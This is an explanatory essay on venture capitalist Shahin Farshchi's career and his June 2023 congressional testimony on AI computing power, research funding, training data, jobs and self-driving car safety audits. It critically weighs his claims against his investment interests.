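# Shahin Farshchi's 2023 testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence, and his views as an investor

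## From chip engineering to venture capital, up to 2022

Shahin Farshchi is an electrical engineer and a partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm with offices in New York and California. Such firms invest other people's money in young companies in return for shares, and profit when a larger company buys those companies or when they list on a stock exchange. On 22 June 2023, Farshchi testified on artificial intelligence before the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, Farshchi (2023) warned that a handful of large companies controlled the computing power that AI developers depend on, and urged Congress to fund shared access. At the time, Lux owned shares in several AI companies, including MosaicML and Hugging Face. He therefore knew first-hand what AI startups spend their money on, and stood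 to gain if Congress lowered those costs. He focused on competition and innovation and said little about AI safety.

Compute means the chips and data centres, and the time on them, that developers need to train and run AI models. Training is the expensive stage, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a very large set of examples. Few young companies own enough chips for this, so they rent compute from cloud providers, of which Farshchi named Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. An open model is one whose trained parameters others can download and run. Some developers instead keep the parameters private and let customers use the model only through the developer's own servers.

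### Education and early work

Farshchi started at a Californian community college in the late 1990s, and at the hearing he called himself "a product of the California Community College system" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science. According to the biography in Futurized's *Shahin Farshchi*, he also worked as a software developer at several Silicon Valley startups and did research on semiconductor manufacturing.

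He graduated during the dot-com bust and took a job at General Motors in Detroit, where he worked on hybrid electric vehicles. He said in Flyover Labs' *Shahin Farshchi, Partner at Lux Capital* (2016) that big-company life did not suit him much, and he went back to California for a doctorate at UCLA. There he researched chips, systems and software to capture and interpret brain signals. According to Lux Capital's *Shahin Farshchi, PhD*, he founded a company based on this research in 2004.

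That company, Vista Integrated Systems, adapted the technology into small wireless monitors for the vital signs of patients being moved around a hospital. Selling into the hospital supply chain proved very difficult, though the engineering was apparently not a problem, and Farshchi decided not to spend the rest of his life doing it. He told the interviewer in MITRE Engenuity's *Lux Capital and Investing in the Differentiators* (2023) that Vista had been "a great science project, but not a great business".

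Farshchi got into venture capital by writing to a number of firms and offering to do their due diligence (checking a startup's technology, market and people before an investment) for free. A friend had advised him to get to know investors before asking them for money. Lux, which was then raising its first fund from institutions, asked him for reports on promising companies and hired him once it had the money. Lux's biography of him dates this to 2006, but he gave the year as 2007 in a written interview with HuffPost from about 2017. He had no experience as an investor, and for a while he was in effect the firm's whole West Coast office.

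### How a venture capital firm earns its money

Lux manages money for large foundations and endowments, as Farshchi told Congress. A venture capital firm pools its investors' money into a fund and buys shares in perhaps a few dozen private companies. It often holds those shares for many years because they are hard to sell. The firm usually charges its investors an annual fee and keeps part of any profit, so the partners who choose the companies have a personal stake in how much those companies eventually sell for.

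Farshchi told HuffPost that startups fail more often than they succeed, so an investor who turned down every one would be right more often than one who said yes. Venture capital makes money because the rare successes are so large. He described learning to give more weight to how much a company might earn in the unlikely event that it succeeded, and said this was hard for someone trained to look for the one right answer.

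The same arithmetic matters for judging his policy advice. A startup that trains AI models pays a good part of its investors' money to a cloud provider. If public funds cover some of that bill, the startup can survive longer on the same investment, and its shareholders keep more of the value. An investor in such companies therefore has a financial interest in subsidised compute, whatever the public merits of the idea. His claims about the market need checking against evidence from people without that interest.

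Partners also help the companies they choose. Farshchi compared himself to a personal coach who helps founders recruit, introduces them to customers and talks through decisions about products and fundraising. Partners also decide whether to put in more money when nobody else will. Farshchi told Flyover Labs that some of the companies that earned Lux its best returns had struggled repeatedly to raise funds and had depended on existing investors to keep going.

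Lux occasionally starts a company itself. Around 2008, when most venture investors in energy were looking at wind and solar power, it set up a business to treat nuclear waste and hired industry veterans to run it. The idea came from Lux co-founder Josh Wolfe. Demand jumped after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. By Farshchi's account, a buyer later paid almost $400 million for the company, and a big part of that money went to Lux as its founder.

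Lux grew quickly over the period. In 2016 it was investing from a $350 million fund and typically put $5 million to $10 million into a company's first large financing round. SmallSat Symposium's *Shahin Farshchi, Partner*, a conference biography from 2020, described Lux as a $2.4 billion firm. Farshchi told Congress in June 2023 that the figure was $5 billion, and Lux's website in 2026 gives $7 billion. Such totals normally include the estimated value of shares the firm has not yet sold, so they measure the firm's size rather than its profit.

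### Four investments

Farshchi, who has called himself "a semiconductor guy", began by investing in chip companies. Two early ones were Silicon Clocks, which made timing components, and SiBeam, which made chips for fast wireless video. Larger chipmakers bought both. He moved into AI by investing in Nervana Systems, which Naveen Rao co-founded in 2014.

Training a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, consists largely of simple arithmetic on enormous tables of numbers. Developers ran this arithmetic on graphics chips, which were originally designed to draw images. Nervana set out to build a chip for the purpose from scratch. Pressman (2016), in *Why Intel Bought Artificial Intelligence Startup Nervana Systems*, reported Rao's promise that the chip would move data in and out at 2.4 terabytes per second. The speed at which chips share data limits how well many of them can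 work together. Nervana released its software before the chip existed. Rao said the software ran on Nvidia's graphics chips in the meantime, while Farshchi remembered it running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Farshchi thought the early release was a cheap and clever way to win over developers before Nervana had a chip to ship.

Intel announced in August 2016 that it was buying Nervana, months before customers could try the first chip. It did not disclose the price. *Intel buys artificial intelligence startup* (2016) cited media reports of more than $350 million, while a source in Xconomy's *Intel Acquires Nervana Systems for Undisclosed Sum* (2016) put the value at around $408 million. Lux shared the proceeds with many other backers. socalTECH's *Nervana Systems Acquired By Intel For $350M* (2016) named ten backers and indicated there were more.

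Intel bought a rival chip designer, Habana Labs, for $2 billion in December 2019 and stopped developing Nervana's chips within weeks, as SiliconANGLE's *Intel dumps its Nervana neural network processors for Habana's AI chips* (2020) reported. In a statement to CRN, Intel explained that Habana's products offered a single design for both training and running models (*Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs*). Nervana's investors had sold more than three years earlier. A venture investment can succeed financially even if the technology never becomes established, and Nervana is better evidence of Farshchi's ability to spot what a large company would buy than of his judgement about chips.

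Planet, which three NASA scientists founded in 2010 to photograph the whole Earth every day, took far longer. Farshchi, who led Lux's investment, recalled that the founders had first put cell phone components into orbit and then fitted a telescope into a satellite the size of a shoebox. Because the satellites were small and cheap, the company could fly many of them. In December 2021 it joined the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a listed shell company, a deal that brought in over $590 million according to Planet Labs' *Planet Announces Closing of Business Combination with dMY Technology Group, Inc. IV* (2021). The terms first announced for the merger valued the combined company at about $2.8 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Planet Labs posts its first adjusted quarterly profit on 58% revenue surge* (2026) reported the company's first adjusted quarterly profit only in September 2026, on quarterly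 revenue of $116.1 million, and attributed the revenue growth to demand from defence and government customers.

Farshchi led Lux's part in forming Flex Logix, which for most of its life sold chip designs rather than finished chips. A chipmaker could license one of its blocks, build it into a larger chip, and change what that part did even after the chip had left the factory. Flaherty, in *ADI buys Flex Logix embedded FPGA assets*, counted over 40 licensees. The company also tried making its own AI chip but gave up and returned to licensing, as Moyer described in *Flex Logix Drops Chips, Sticks With IP*. It raised $82 million in total, according to Jon Peddie Research, including $55 million in a March 2021 round that Lux joined. Analog Devices, a large US chipmaker, bought it in November 2024 and declined to disclose the terms, according to Ward-Foxton (2024) in *Flex Logix Acquired By Analog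 Devices*, so it is unknown whether Lux made or lost money on the investment.

The fourth company, Aeva, makes sensors that autonomous machines use to perceive their surroundings. Lux also helped form the company, which had listed on the New York Stock Exchange by the time of the hearing.

Two sales and two listings are a much better record than the average venture investor's. But Farshchi and Lux chose which companies to put in his biographies, and given the odds he himself describes, they must have left out failures.

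### What he looked for in a company

Farshchi told Flyover Labs in 2016 that Lux wanted new technologies that could disrupt industries worth billions of dollars. In individual deals, he concentrated on the founders. He wanted people who could describe what they meant to build well enough to recruit the best engineers, who he thought would attract others. Describing the firm's taste in an interview with Fortune (2018), Wolfe said he was looking for "rebel scientists or outsiders" whose projects sounded like science fiction.

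Farshchi's emphasis on founders came partly from a mistake. He had entered venture capital as a scientist, and in his early years he worried mostly about whether a team could deliver the technology it promised. He found that good teams usually did, though late and over budget. The more common problem was that customers would not pay. He came to think that he should have assumed the technology would work and asked whether there was a worthwhile business in it.

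Finding that out is hard, because a potential customer loses nothing by sounding keen. Farshchi adapted a question from a summer job selling cars at a Nissan dealership, where his trainers had taught him to ask what it would take for the customer to buy that day. As an investor, he asked a startup's prospective customers what it would take for them to commit to a partnership. A serious customer would name conditions, such as a level of performance or a volume of production, and he was far more interested if the startup could meet them with the money it was about to raise. He also wanted the customer to be worth many millions of dollars in sales.

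He gave HuffPost a related explanation for the previous decade's failures in "deep tech", companies whose products rest on new science or engineering. Their founders had expected a successful laboratory demonstration to bring in the next round of money, but other investors waited for proof at full scale, so the early investors ended up covering all the costs of getting there. Biofuel companies had to show that a plant could produce hundreds of thousands of tons. Battery companies needed factories before any electronics maker would risk using their product. Chip startups had to pay for large software and support teams while their famous customers placed small orders at thin margins.

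His later interviews are available mostly as short summaries. On the podcast Seed to Scale, he said that Lux tended to find new themes "at the fringes of our existing companies". Ingersoll reported in *Lux Capital Bets On Deep-Tech Founders Before They Have Companies* that the firm would write cheques of $10 million to $15 million for people it believed in, even before they had a company. In the November 2021 Futurized episode *Investing in Sci-Tech Futures*, the host paraphrased him as saying that iconoclastic founders need unconventional investors.

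AI came up in these conversations mainly as a field to invest in. In 2016 he also said AI would inevitably exceed humans, and asked how people would then keep up. He suggested better ways of connecting people with machines, preferably without surgery, and mentioned virtual reality as a step in that direction. He did not discuss whether such systems would be safe.

Farshchi's interview closest in time to the hearing, with MITRE Engenuity in April 2023, was about chip startups. He thought they lacked experienced leaders and engineers who could write the software that makes a chip usable, but not willing investors. A new chip had to be several times better than the established product, perhaps ten times, before a cautious customer would consider it. He also saw an obstacle that good management could not remove, which was access to factories. Most chip startups own none and depend on manufacturers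 such as TSMC of Taiwan, where they compete for capacity with customers the size of Qualcomm. He likened them to a tiny cargo waiting for space on a rocket whose main payload has paid for most of the launch. He hoped the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States, would lead to more factories there and leave some capacity for small firms.

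## The June 2023 statement: competition, computing power and research money

### The hearing

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF) and several other federal research agencies. It held its hearing on AI on Thursday 22 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. (The transcript from Hendrix misdates it to 22 July, which was a Saturday.) Chairman Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, asked how Congress could support AI innovation "so that it advances our national interest", according to the official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He worried that China was catching up but did not want to copy its state-directed industrial policy.

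Farshchi was one of five witnesses the committee heard. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran the non-profit research organisation RAND; Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had worked on the accountability of Twitter's algorithms; Dewey Murdick, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University; and Clement Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. When Lucas introduced Delangue, he told the committee that Farshchi's firm, Lux, had led Hugging Face's last financing round.

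Farshchi submitted a written statement and gave a shorter, somewhat different version aloud. In writing, he described the existing market as a "huge concentration of resources", but aloud he said that such a concentration could come about if Congress did not widen access. He complained about the terms on which cloud providers invest in startups only in the spoken version, and discussed transparency only in the written one.

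### Why he thought competition was at risk

Farshchi wrote that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere spend over $100 million to train their largest language models, and that models for video analysis or numerical problems cost roughly as much. He gave no source for these figures. He argued that developers have to rent computing power from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so much of the money invested in AI startups goes to those three companies and helps pay for their expansion, even when a startup wants to challenge them. The three companies also hold vast amounts of personal data and train their own models.

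In his spoken statement, Farshchi added that Google and Microsoft were investing heavily in AI startups on condition that the startups spent the money only on the investor's cloud. He did not accuse Amazon of this. His only example was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and he did not describe the terms of any contract.

An invented example shows how the loop would work. Suppose a cloud provider buys $100 million of shares in a startup, which must spend all the money on the provider's cloud. If serving the startup costs the provider $60 million in chips, electricity and staff, it has in effect paid $60 million for shares that would cost any other investor $100 million. The startup then raises another $50 million from a venture capital firm and spends $30 million of it on the same cloud, because its software and data are already there. Providing that service costs $18 million, which leaves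 the provider $12 million for more chips. A smaller cloud company gets no business from either round and falls further behind.

The provider does take a risk in this example, since it loses the $60 million it spent if the startup fails. The startup may also get compute that nobody else would have paid for. How much the arrangement harms competition depends on whether startups can raise money elsewhere and how easily they can switch cloud providers. Farshchi offered no evidence on either point.

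Farshchi compared the situation with Standard Oil, through which John D. Rockefeller came to control about nine-tenths of American oil refining by around 1880. Oil producers needed refineries much as AI startups need data centres, and a company that controls such a stage can profit from everyone who depends on it. Standard Oil also used its size to get cheaper rates from the railways, which smaller refiners could not match. The comparison works in those respects, but Standard Oil was a single company that had bought up many of its rivals, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete with one another for customers. They also depend on suppliers, above all the chipmaker Nvidia, which he left out of his account.

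Farshchi's remedy also differs from the one used against Standard Oil, whose break-up the Supreme Court upheld in 1911. He wanted public money to strengthen the cloud providers' competitors and customers, and did not ask Congress to break up the providers or restrict their investments.

### A public supply of compute

A plan for part of this already existed. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system to give researchers and students access to compute, data and tools. A task force of 12 people from universities, government and private organisations, including a vice president at Google Cloud, started work in June 2021. Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), came out that January and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. In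 the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), supporters of the plan stressed wider participation in research and American competitiveness.

The task force proposed using machines supplied by universities, national laboratories and companies, rather than one giant government computer. Users would apply for time on them through a single website. An independent organisation would run the system day to day, with money and supervision from one federal agency. A majority of the task force wanted that agency to be the NSF. Most of the budget, $2.25 billion, would pay for the computers, data and other resources, with new investment every two years to keep the equipment up to date.

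Farshchi urged Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR. He went further than the task force by also wanting federal incentives for companies trying to compete with Microsoft, Google and Amazon in supplying compute, and he suggested "perhaps even endowing compute resources directly" to startups and researchers.

NAIRR met the needs of researchers better than it addressed the competition problem Farshchi had described. Its main users would be people at universities, non-profits and government bodies. Startups and small businesses would qualify if they had won a federal small-business research grant or something similar, which many venture-backed companies never seek. The task force also expected to buy some of the computing time from commercial cloud providers, so part of the money could have gone to the companies whose dominance worried him.

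NAIRR's budget was also too small to put more than a handful of startups on a level with OpenAI. At Farshchi's own figure of $100 million per model, the entire $2.25 billion would have paid for 22 training runs in six years, with nothing left for anyone else. The money could instead have helped many researchers run smaller experiments.

Farshchi also used the task force's report to warn about China, writing that researchers there published more AI scholarship and filed more patent applications than Americans. The NAIRR Task Force did report that China was far ahead in patent applications and had overtaken the United States in citations of journal papers. But Farshchi left out its findings that the United States held more granted AI patents than any other country and that American conference papers were still the most cited.

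Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said in her opening statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that only large companies and the best-resourced institutions had enough computing power and training data. During questions, she recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told members of Congress it might not be possible to catch up with the three big companies. She asked whether a government-built alternative was viable.

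Farshchi believed the government could "quickly catch up" with the three companies if it built a resource specifically for training large language models. The companies, he said, had originally built their data centres for internal use and had since repurposed them for training AI. A chip designer has to choose between a chip that can do many things and one that does a single thing very well. He compared such a resource to the specialised equipment the country had built for the Second World War and the Persian Gulf War.

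The engineering principle is sound, and it was the idea behind Nervana, the AI chip company he had backed. But Google had already been designing its own neural network chips for years, so the companies he was talking about were not relying only on repurposed hardware. A government project would also have needed a manufacturer for its chips. Two months earlier, Farshchi had told MITRE Engenuity how hard it was for small chip companies to get factory space. The government would have had more bargaining power than a startup, but he did not tell Lofgren how it would get the chips or what they would cost.

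### Larger grants for fewer researchers

Farshchi's other main request was for more research grants to go to the top investigators in a field. He wrote that the Defense Department already funds research this way, whereas the NSF tends to spread its money over a larger number of investigators. In his view, OpenAI had shown the value of concentration by pulling ahead in large language models while its rivals experimented with many different technologies.

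There is a reasonable case for this. If research at the frontier is expensive, a grant too small to pay for a serious experiment may achieve very little. But it is hard to know beforehand who the top researchers will be. Venture capital firms face the same problem, which they handle by spreading each fund over dozens of companies.

Farshchi admitted that concentrating money was "in tension with the need for democratizing the tools" of AI research. He asked Congress to balance the two by widening access and funding frontier work, but did not suggest how to divide the money. OpenAI is an awkward example to follow, since he had just named its dominance and its ties to Microsoft as part of the competition problem.

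As evidence, he cited two researchers, John Schulman and Jonathan Ho, whose work he credited to DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Scientific papers normally name their funders, so his claim can be checked against the papers describing that work.

Schulman, who later co-founded OpenAI, was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he and his colleagues wrote *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). Their method, TRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A program that changes its behaviour too sharply after one batch of trials can lose what it has already learned, so TRPO limits how much each update can change that behaviour. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk this way. Schulman later developed a simpler successor, PPO, which OpenAI used in training ChatGPT.

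The TRPO paper's acknowledgements list a DARPA Young Faculty Award, along with money from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. Farshchi was therefore right that DARPA helped pay for the work. But students do not receive Young Faculty Awards, so the money presumably reached Schulman through an early-career professor. Funding such a professor is different from giving large sums to the acknowledged leaders of a field.

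Ho's paper, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), gives him less support. Ho and his colleagues trained a neural network to remove noise from pictures. The network could then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time over a thousand steps. The leading method until then had been the adversarial network, in which one program makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. On a standard test with small images, where lower scores are better, Ho's method scored 3.17 and the best adversarial network that also worked without category labels scored 3.26. Diffusion models later displaced adversarial networks, as Farshchi said, but the models in this paper did not yet respond to text.

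The paper's acknowledgements credit an award from the Office of Naval Research, which is part of the Defense Department, and a graduate fellowship from the NSF, whose approach Farshchi was contrasting with the military's. They do not mention DARPA, though it may have supported Ho's work at other times. The paper drew on both of the funding systems Farshchi was comparing, and on computing power from Google's cloud, so it can hardly show that one system works better than the other.

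Two successes chosen in hindsight would be weak evidence even if every detail were right. Farshchi did not attempt a proper comparison, which would also count the heavily funded researchers who produced little and the important results that came from small grants.

### Transparency and safety

In the written statement, Farshchi also expressed concern that leading AI companies would be tempted to reveal less about their work to keep their lead over competitors. He quoted the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January 2023, to argue that nobody can hold a developer accountable without transparency. He urged Congress to be sceptical of companies that gave competition or safety as a reason for secrecy.

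This is a fair warning, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company is keeping something secret to protect the public or to protect its profits. But he did not say what companies should disclose. Publishing the results of safety tests is very different from publishing a model's parameters, which a developer cannot take back once others have downloaded them. He also did not suggest how Congress should recognise when secrecy was justified. Matheny took that question more seriously in his proposals for testing the largest models.

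Farshchi also discussed safety when describing Fiddler AI, a Lux company that sells tools for monitoring and explaining AI systems. He wrote that "alignment and safety issues" were becoming critical for turning AI into products. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend. He said Fiddler's tools helped businesses avoid hurting themselves through biased models or "algorithms going rogue". He treated safety here as a practical problem for companies that use AI, and his statement took no position on whether advanced AI could threaten society as a whole, a possibility Lofgren had raised in her opening remarks.

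### What Lux stood to gain

Farshchi used Lux's companies as examples throughout. Besides Hugging Face and Fiddler, he described three others in the written statement: the defence company Anduril, the driving-software company Applied Intuition, and MosaicML, which helped businesses train and run their own models. When he spoke, he kept Hugging Face and MosaicML and added Runway, whose software generates video from text and images.

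His boldest claims were about MosaicML. He said its language models had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, and that its open model MPT-7B was the most downloaded large language model in history. He did not specify which models had beaten GPT-3 or on what tests, and he gave no download figures. GPT-3 was three years old by then, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 that March. The download claim depends partly on what counts as a large language model, because developers had been downloading OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 since 2019. Downloads are also a poor measure of quality, because one user can download the same model many times.

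Farshchi also made the more useful point that MosaicML gave customers the whole model, while OpenAI's customers had to send their data to OpenAI's servers. A hospital or bank might well prefer to keep its records in-house, which can make an open model the better choice even if it is less capable.

Several of his proposals would have helped these companies. Free compute for startups would have cut costs for companies like MosaicML and Runway, if they had qualified, and more competition among cloud providers could have lowered prices for everyone training models. Pressure on the leading developers to be more open would have helped Hugging Face, which depends on people sharing models, and Fiddler, which sells tools for inspecting them. The benefit from larger research grants is less direct, but Lux looks for scientists whose new technology could become the basis of a company, and public grants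 pay for much of the early work.

Lux Capital also used the hearing afterwards in its quarterly letter, *Lux Q2 2023 Report* (2023), mentioning that a partner had testified "alongside AI leader and Lux-family company Hugging Face". In the same letter, the firm praised Hugging Face for opening up technology that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had guarded closely, much the same contrast that Farshchi had drawn for Congress.

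None of this makes his argument wrong. He told the committee which companies Lux had invested in, and people with other interests partly agreed with him. Five months before the hearing, the NAIRR Task Force, which included a member from Google Cloud, had concluded that access to computing power and data was becoming concentrated in large companies, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. That supports his claim that many researchers lacked the means to work at the frontier, but the committee had only his word that the cloud providers' investments were shutting out rivals.

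## His answers on rules, data, jobs and self-driving cars

Questions took up most of the two-hour hearing, and Farshchi answered six members. Lofgren asked about compute, and the others asked about defence, community colleges, self-driving cars, training data and OpenAI's finances. Members also sent questions after the hearing, and his written replies fill pages 97 to 99 of the printed record. The web text of the record from the House Science Committee lists those replies in its contents but omits them.

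### Defence

Lucas asked how civilian AI research had changed defence technology, and where the relationship between the two was heading. Farshchi expected private companies and the government to grow closer. He said open-source software, which anyone can download and build on, meant that defence companies no longer had to reinvent everything. Venture capital firms, he said, had also become keen to fund companies that sold to the US government or made dual-use products, which serve both civilian and military or government customers. He gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the rocket maker SpaceX as examples of government suppliers that had made their investors a lot of money.

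Both examples support his point about private money. He did not claim that either company owed its success to open software. He also did not describe any military use of AI, although Lucas had asked for that first. His written statement did give an example, describing how Anduril, one of Lux's companies, combines data from many sensors into a single picture for the military.

He also left out the obvious drawback of open software, that foreign armed forces can download it too. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later asked Delangue how the United States could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue replied that open research had put the country ahead and that growing secrecy was eroding its lead. Matheny was more cautious about the largest models and wanted developers to test them for misuse before publishing them.

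### Training data

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what computing and data smaller companies needed. Farshchi said it was "still the wild west". Companies had to train their models on something, but did not know whether using a particular dataset would be illegal or unethical. He suggested that the government supply data and instruct companies and researchers to use it. In his written statement, he had similarly asked the country to open up data "it has captured" to people building large models.

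An approved collection would help a startup more than it would help Google, which has plenty of lawyers and a great deal of its own data. It would also be fairly easy to begin, since US copyright does not cover what federal employees write as part of their jobs. But Farshchi did not say which data he meant. Health and tax records raise serious privacy problems, and a model cannot learn to write from weather measurements. He also did not say whether companies could still use other sources. Allowing them would leave the doubt about those sources unresolved, while banning them would force companies to give up most of the web text that developers use to train language models.

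The members themselves disagreed about the law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought the answer lay in fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Darrell Issa, another California Republican, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for copyright, spoke of "stealing". Lofgren said the courts would probably decide before Congress did.

Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI and left open whether training generative AI is fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

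### Jobs

Max Miller, an Ohio Republican, asked what community colleges could do to prepare people for work in AI. Farshchi recalled that his own college prepared students to transfer to a university or trained them for existing trades. He saw room for something between becoming a mechanic and transferring to Berkeley, with colleges retraining current workers for jobs that AI would create within the next couple of years.

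He had talked about automation before, on the LA Venture podcast. According to Ingersoll's summary, Farshchi thought automation would eliminate jobs, but mostly ones that employers found hard to fill, and that the new jobs would be more attractive. Employers and colleges would have to educate workers for them.

This is an optimistic forecast, and he offered the committee no evidence for it. A job can be hard to fill because it pays poorly, and the person doing it may still have no better option. Colleges would also have to design courses for new jobs, none of which he named, before employers had settled what those jobs involved. Murdick's suggestion of short courses and certificates that workers could add to over time would at least reduce the loss from a wrong guess. Chowdhury wanted compensation as well as retraining for people whose jobs disappeared.

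### OpenAI's finances

Lieu cited an estimate that OpenAI had lost over $500 million the previous year, and asked Farshchi whether it could ever be profitable. Farshchi said he was not close to the company and did not know its commercial plans. He believed AI could eventually have "a net positive economic impact on society", but when Lieu pressed him about OpenAI, he said he had no answer.

That was a reasonable answer about a private company's accounts, particularly from an investor in one of its competitors. But the question mattered for his argument, because if large language models could not earn back what they cost, OpenAI's lead would last only as long as Microsoft or someone else kept funding it. Delangue answered more generally that he expected most businesses to use smaller, specialised models that were cheaper to run. His example was a bank's customer service chatbot, which does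 not need to explain the meaning of life.

### Rules for AI models

Lofgren asked the witnesses to compare licensing, which requires a developer to get permission first, with registration, which only requires it to make itself known to the government. She leaned towards registration because she doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system. Chowdhury answered that strict licensing would stop students from experimenting, and that a requirement might apply only above a certain scale of impact. Farshchi did not take a side. He mentioned the debate only later, as an example of the uncertainty facing companies that needed data.

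He also did not propose any test that a model should pass before its release, but Matheny recommended safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, before developers deploy very large models. Matheny also recommended risk assessments before they train those models. Companies would also have to report very large training runs, such as those of more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 290 days to reach that total, so the requirement would not have affected a student or a typical startup. President Biden used the same threshold in an executive order that October, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

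Matheny proposed to enforce some of this through cloud providers. The government buys a lot of computing from them, and its contracts could oblige them to require safety tests from every customer that trains a large model. This depends on the same concentration that worried Farshchi, because conditions are much easier to write into three contracts than into thirty. The government can have both more competition and enforceable tests if new providers also want federal contracts, or if a public resource such as NAIRR sets the same conditions for its users. Nobody at the hearing discussed how to combine the two aims.

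Chowdhury put more weight on people outside the companies. She asked for independent researchers to have access to models, and for legal protection for those who look for flaws in good faith, since companies sometimes threaten to sue them. At Twitter, her team had invited the public to examine the program that cropped photographs. Outsiders found two flaws that her highly qualified staff had missed: adding a single dot could change the crop, and the program tended to cut out people in camouflage.

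She rejected the idea that rules stifle innovation, saying "Brakes help you drive faster". When large companies she advised decided against using an AI system, it was nearly always because they could not predict what it would do or whether it would break the law. That is one consultant's recollection, and rules can also cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford to. Still, Farshchi reasoned in much the same way about data. He too thought companies would move faster if the government told them what was allowed.

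### His standard for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars were the only technology for which Farshchi told the committee that a safety test should come before use. He had led Lux's investments in the field, and in November 2020 he discussed it for 80 minutes with the podcast host Jim Rutt. The episode's page, *EP94 Shahin Farshchi on Self-Driving Tech* (2020), has no transcript but lists topics including backup safeguards, unusual situations on the road, and liability. It also names Zoox, a robotaxi developer, among the companies he had funded.

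Amazon acquired Zoox in 2020 (Lampinen, 2022, *Mark Rosekind weighs in on AV innovation and regulation balance*). Lux had therefore sold a driverless car company to one of the three cloud providers that Farshchi later described as too dominant. At the time of the hearing, Lux still owned shares in Applied Intuition, whose software helps manufacturers test autonomous vehicles, partly through simulation. A law requiring proof that such vehicles were safe would probably have brought Applied Intuition more customers. Farshchi had disclosed the investment in his written statement but did not mention it when he answered questions about safety.

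Those questions came from Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat. Leaders of bus workers' unions in his state had told him they were worried about driverless buses, and he asked how anyone could be sure such vehicles were safe enough for schoolchildren and protected against hackers. Farshchi did not address hacking. He used aviation as his model for safety, because aircraft had to meet certain requirements before they could fly and flying had become one of the safest ways to travel. Self-driving cars, he said, were still where aviation had been in the early twentieth century. Engineers were changing them rapidly and did not yet know all the ways they could fail. Once the technology had matured, regulators could identify its weak points and design tests for them, as they had for crashworthiness.

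Aviation and crash safety are different precedents, however. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the auto safety regulator checks some of them later. Farshchi seemed to want a system closer to aviation's, since he said self-driving cars should pass an audit before "we should consider them for use".

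Farshchi said self-driving cars were "perhaps 98% safe" and needed to be 99.999% safe, but he didn't explain what the percentages measured. They are best taken as a loose way of saying that the last improvements are the hardest. If they were the share of miles driven without an accident, 99.999% would mean one accident per 100,000 miles, the figure he used a moment later for a human driver. But 98% would mean one every 50 miles, and no company could have kept such a car on the road.

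### How many miles an audit would need

More precisely, he proposed that if human drivers cause an accident every 100,000 miles, an audit should show that a self-driving car can drive at least that far safely. But accidents happen partly by chance, so a bad car can get through 100,000 miles without one, while a good car can have one sooner.

Suppose accidents occur at random but at a steady average rate. If a car would have *m* accidents on average over some distance, its chance of having none is e^−*m*, where e is about 2.718. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has an *m* of 1 over 100,000 miles, so its chance of having no accidents is 37%. A car twice as dangerous has an *m* of 2 and would have a 14% chance of passing the audit.

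A longer test catches more of the cars that are less safe than a human driver. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than a human driver, the test must be long enough that a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That takes about 300,000 miles without an accident.

| The car's actual safety | Chance of no accident in 100,000 miles | Chance of no accident in 300,000 miles |
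|---|---|---|
| Twice as dangerous as a human | 14% | 0.2% |
| As safe as a human | 37% | 5% |
| Twice as safe | 61% | 22% |
| Ten times as safe | 90% | 74% |

The longer test is also hard for good cars to pass, since one twice as safe as a human driver would fail it nearly four times out of five. Regulators could instead allow a few accidents over a greater distance. They would also have to decide what counts as an accident. US police record about six million crashes a year over roughly three trillion miles of driving, or one per half a million miles, but many minor bumps go unreported.

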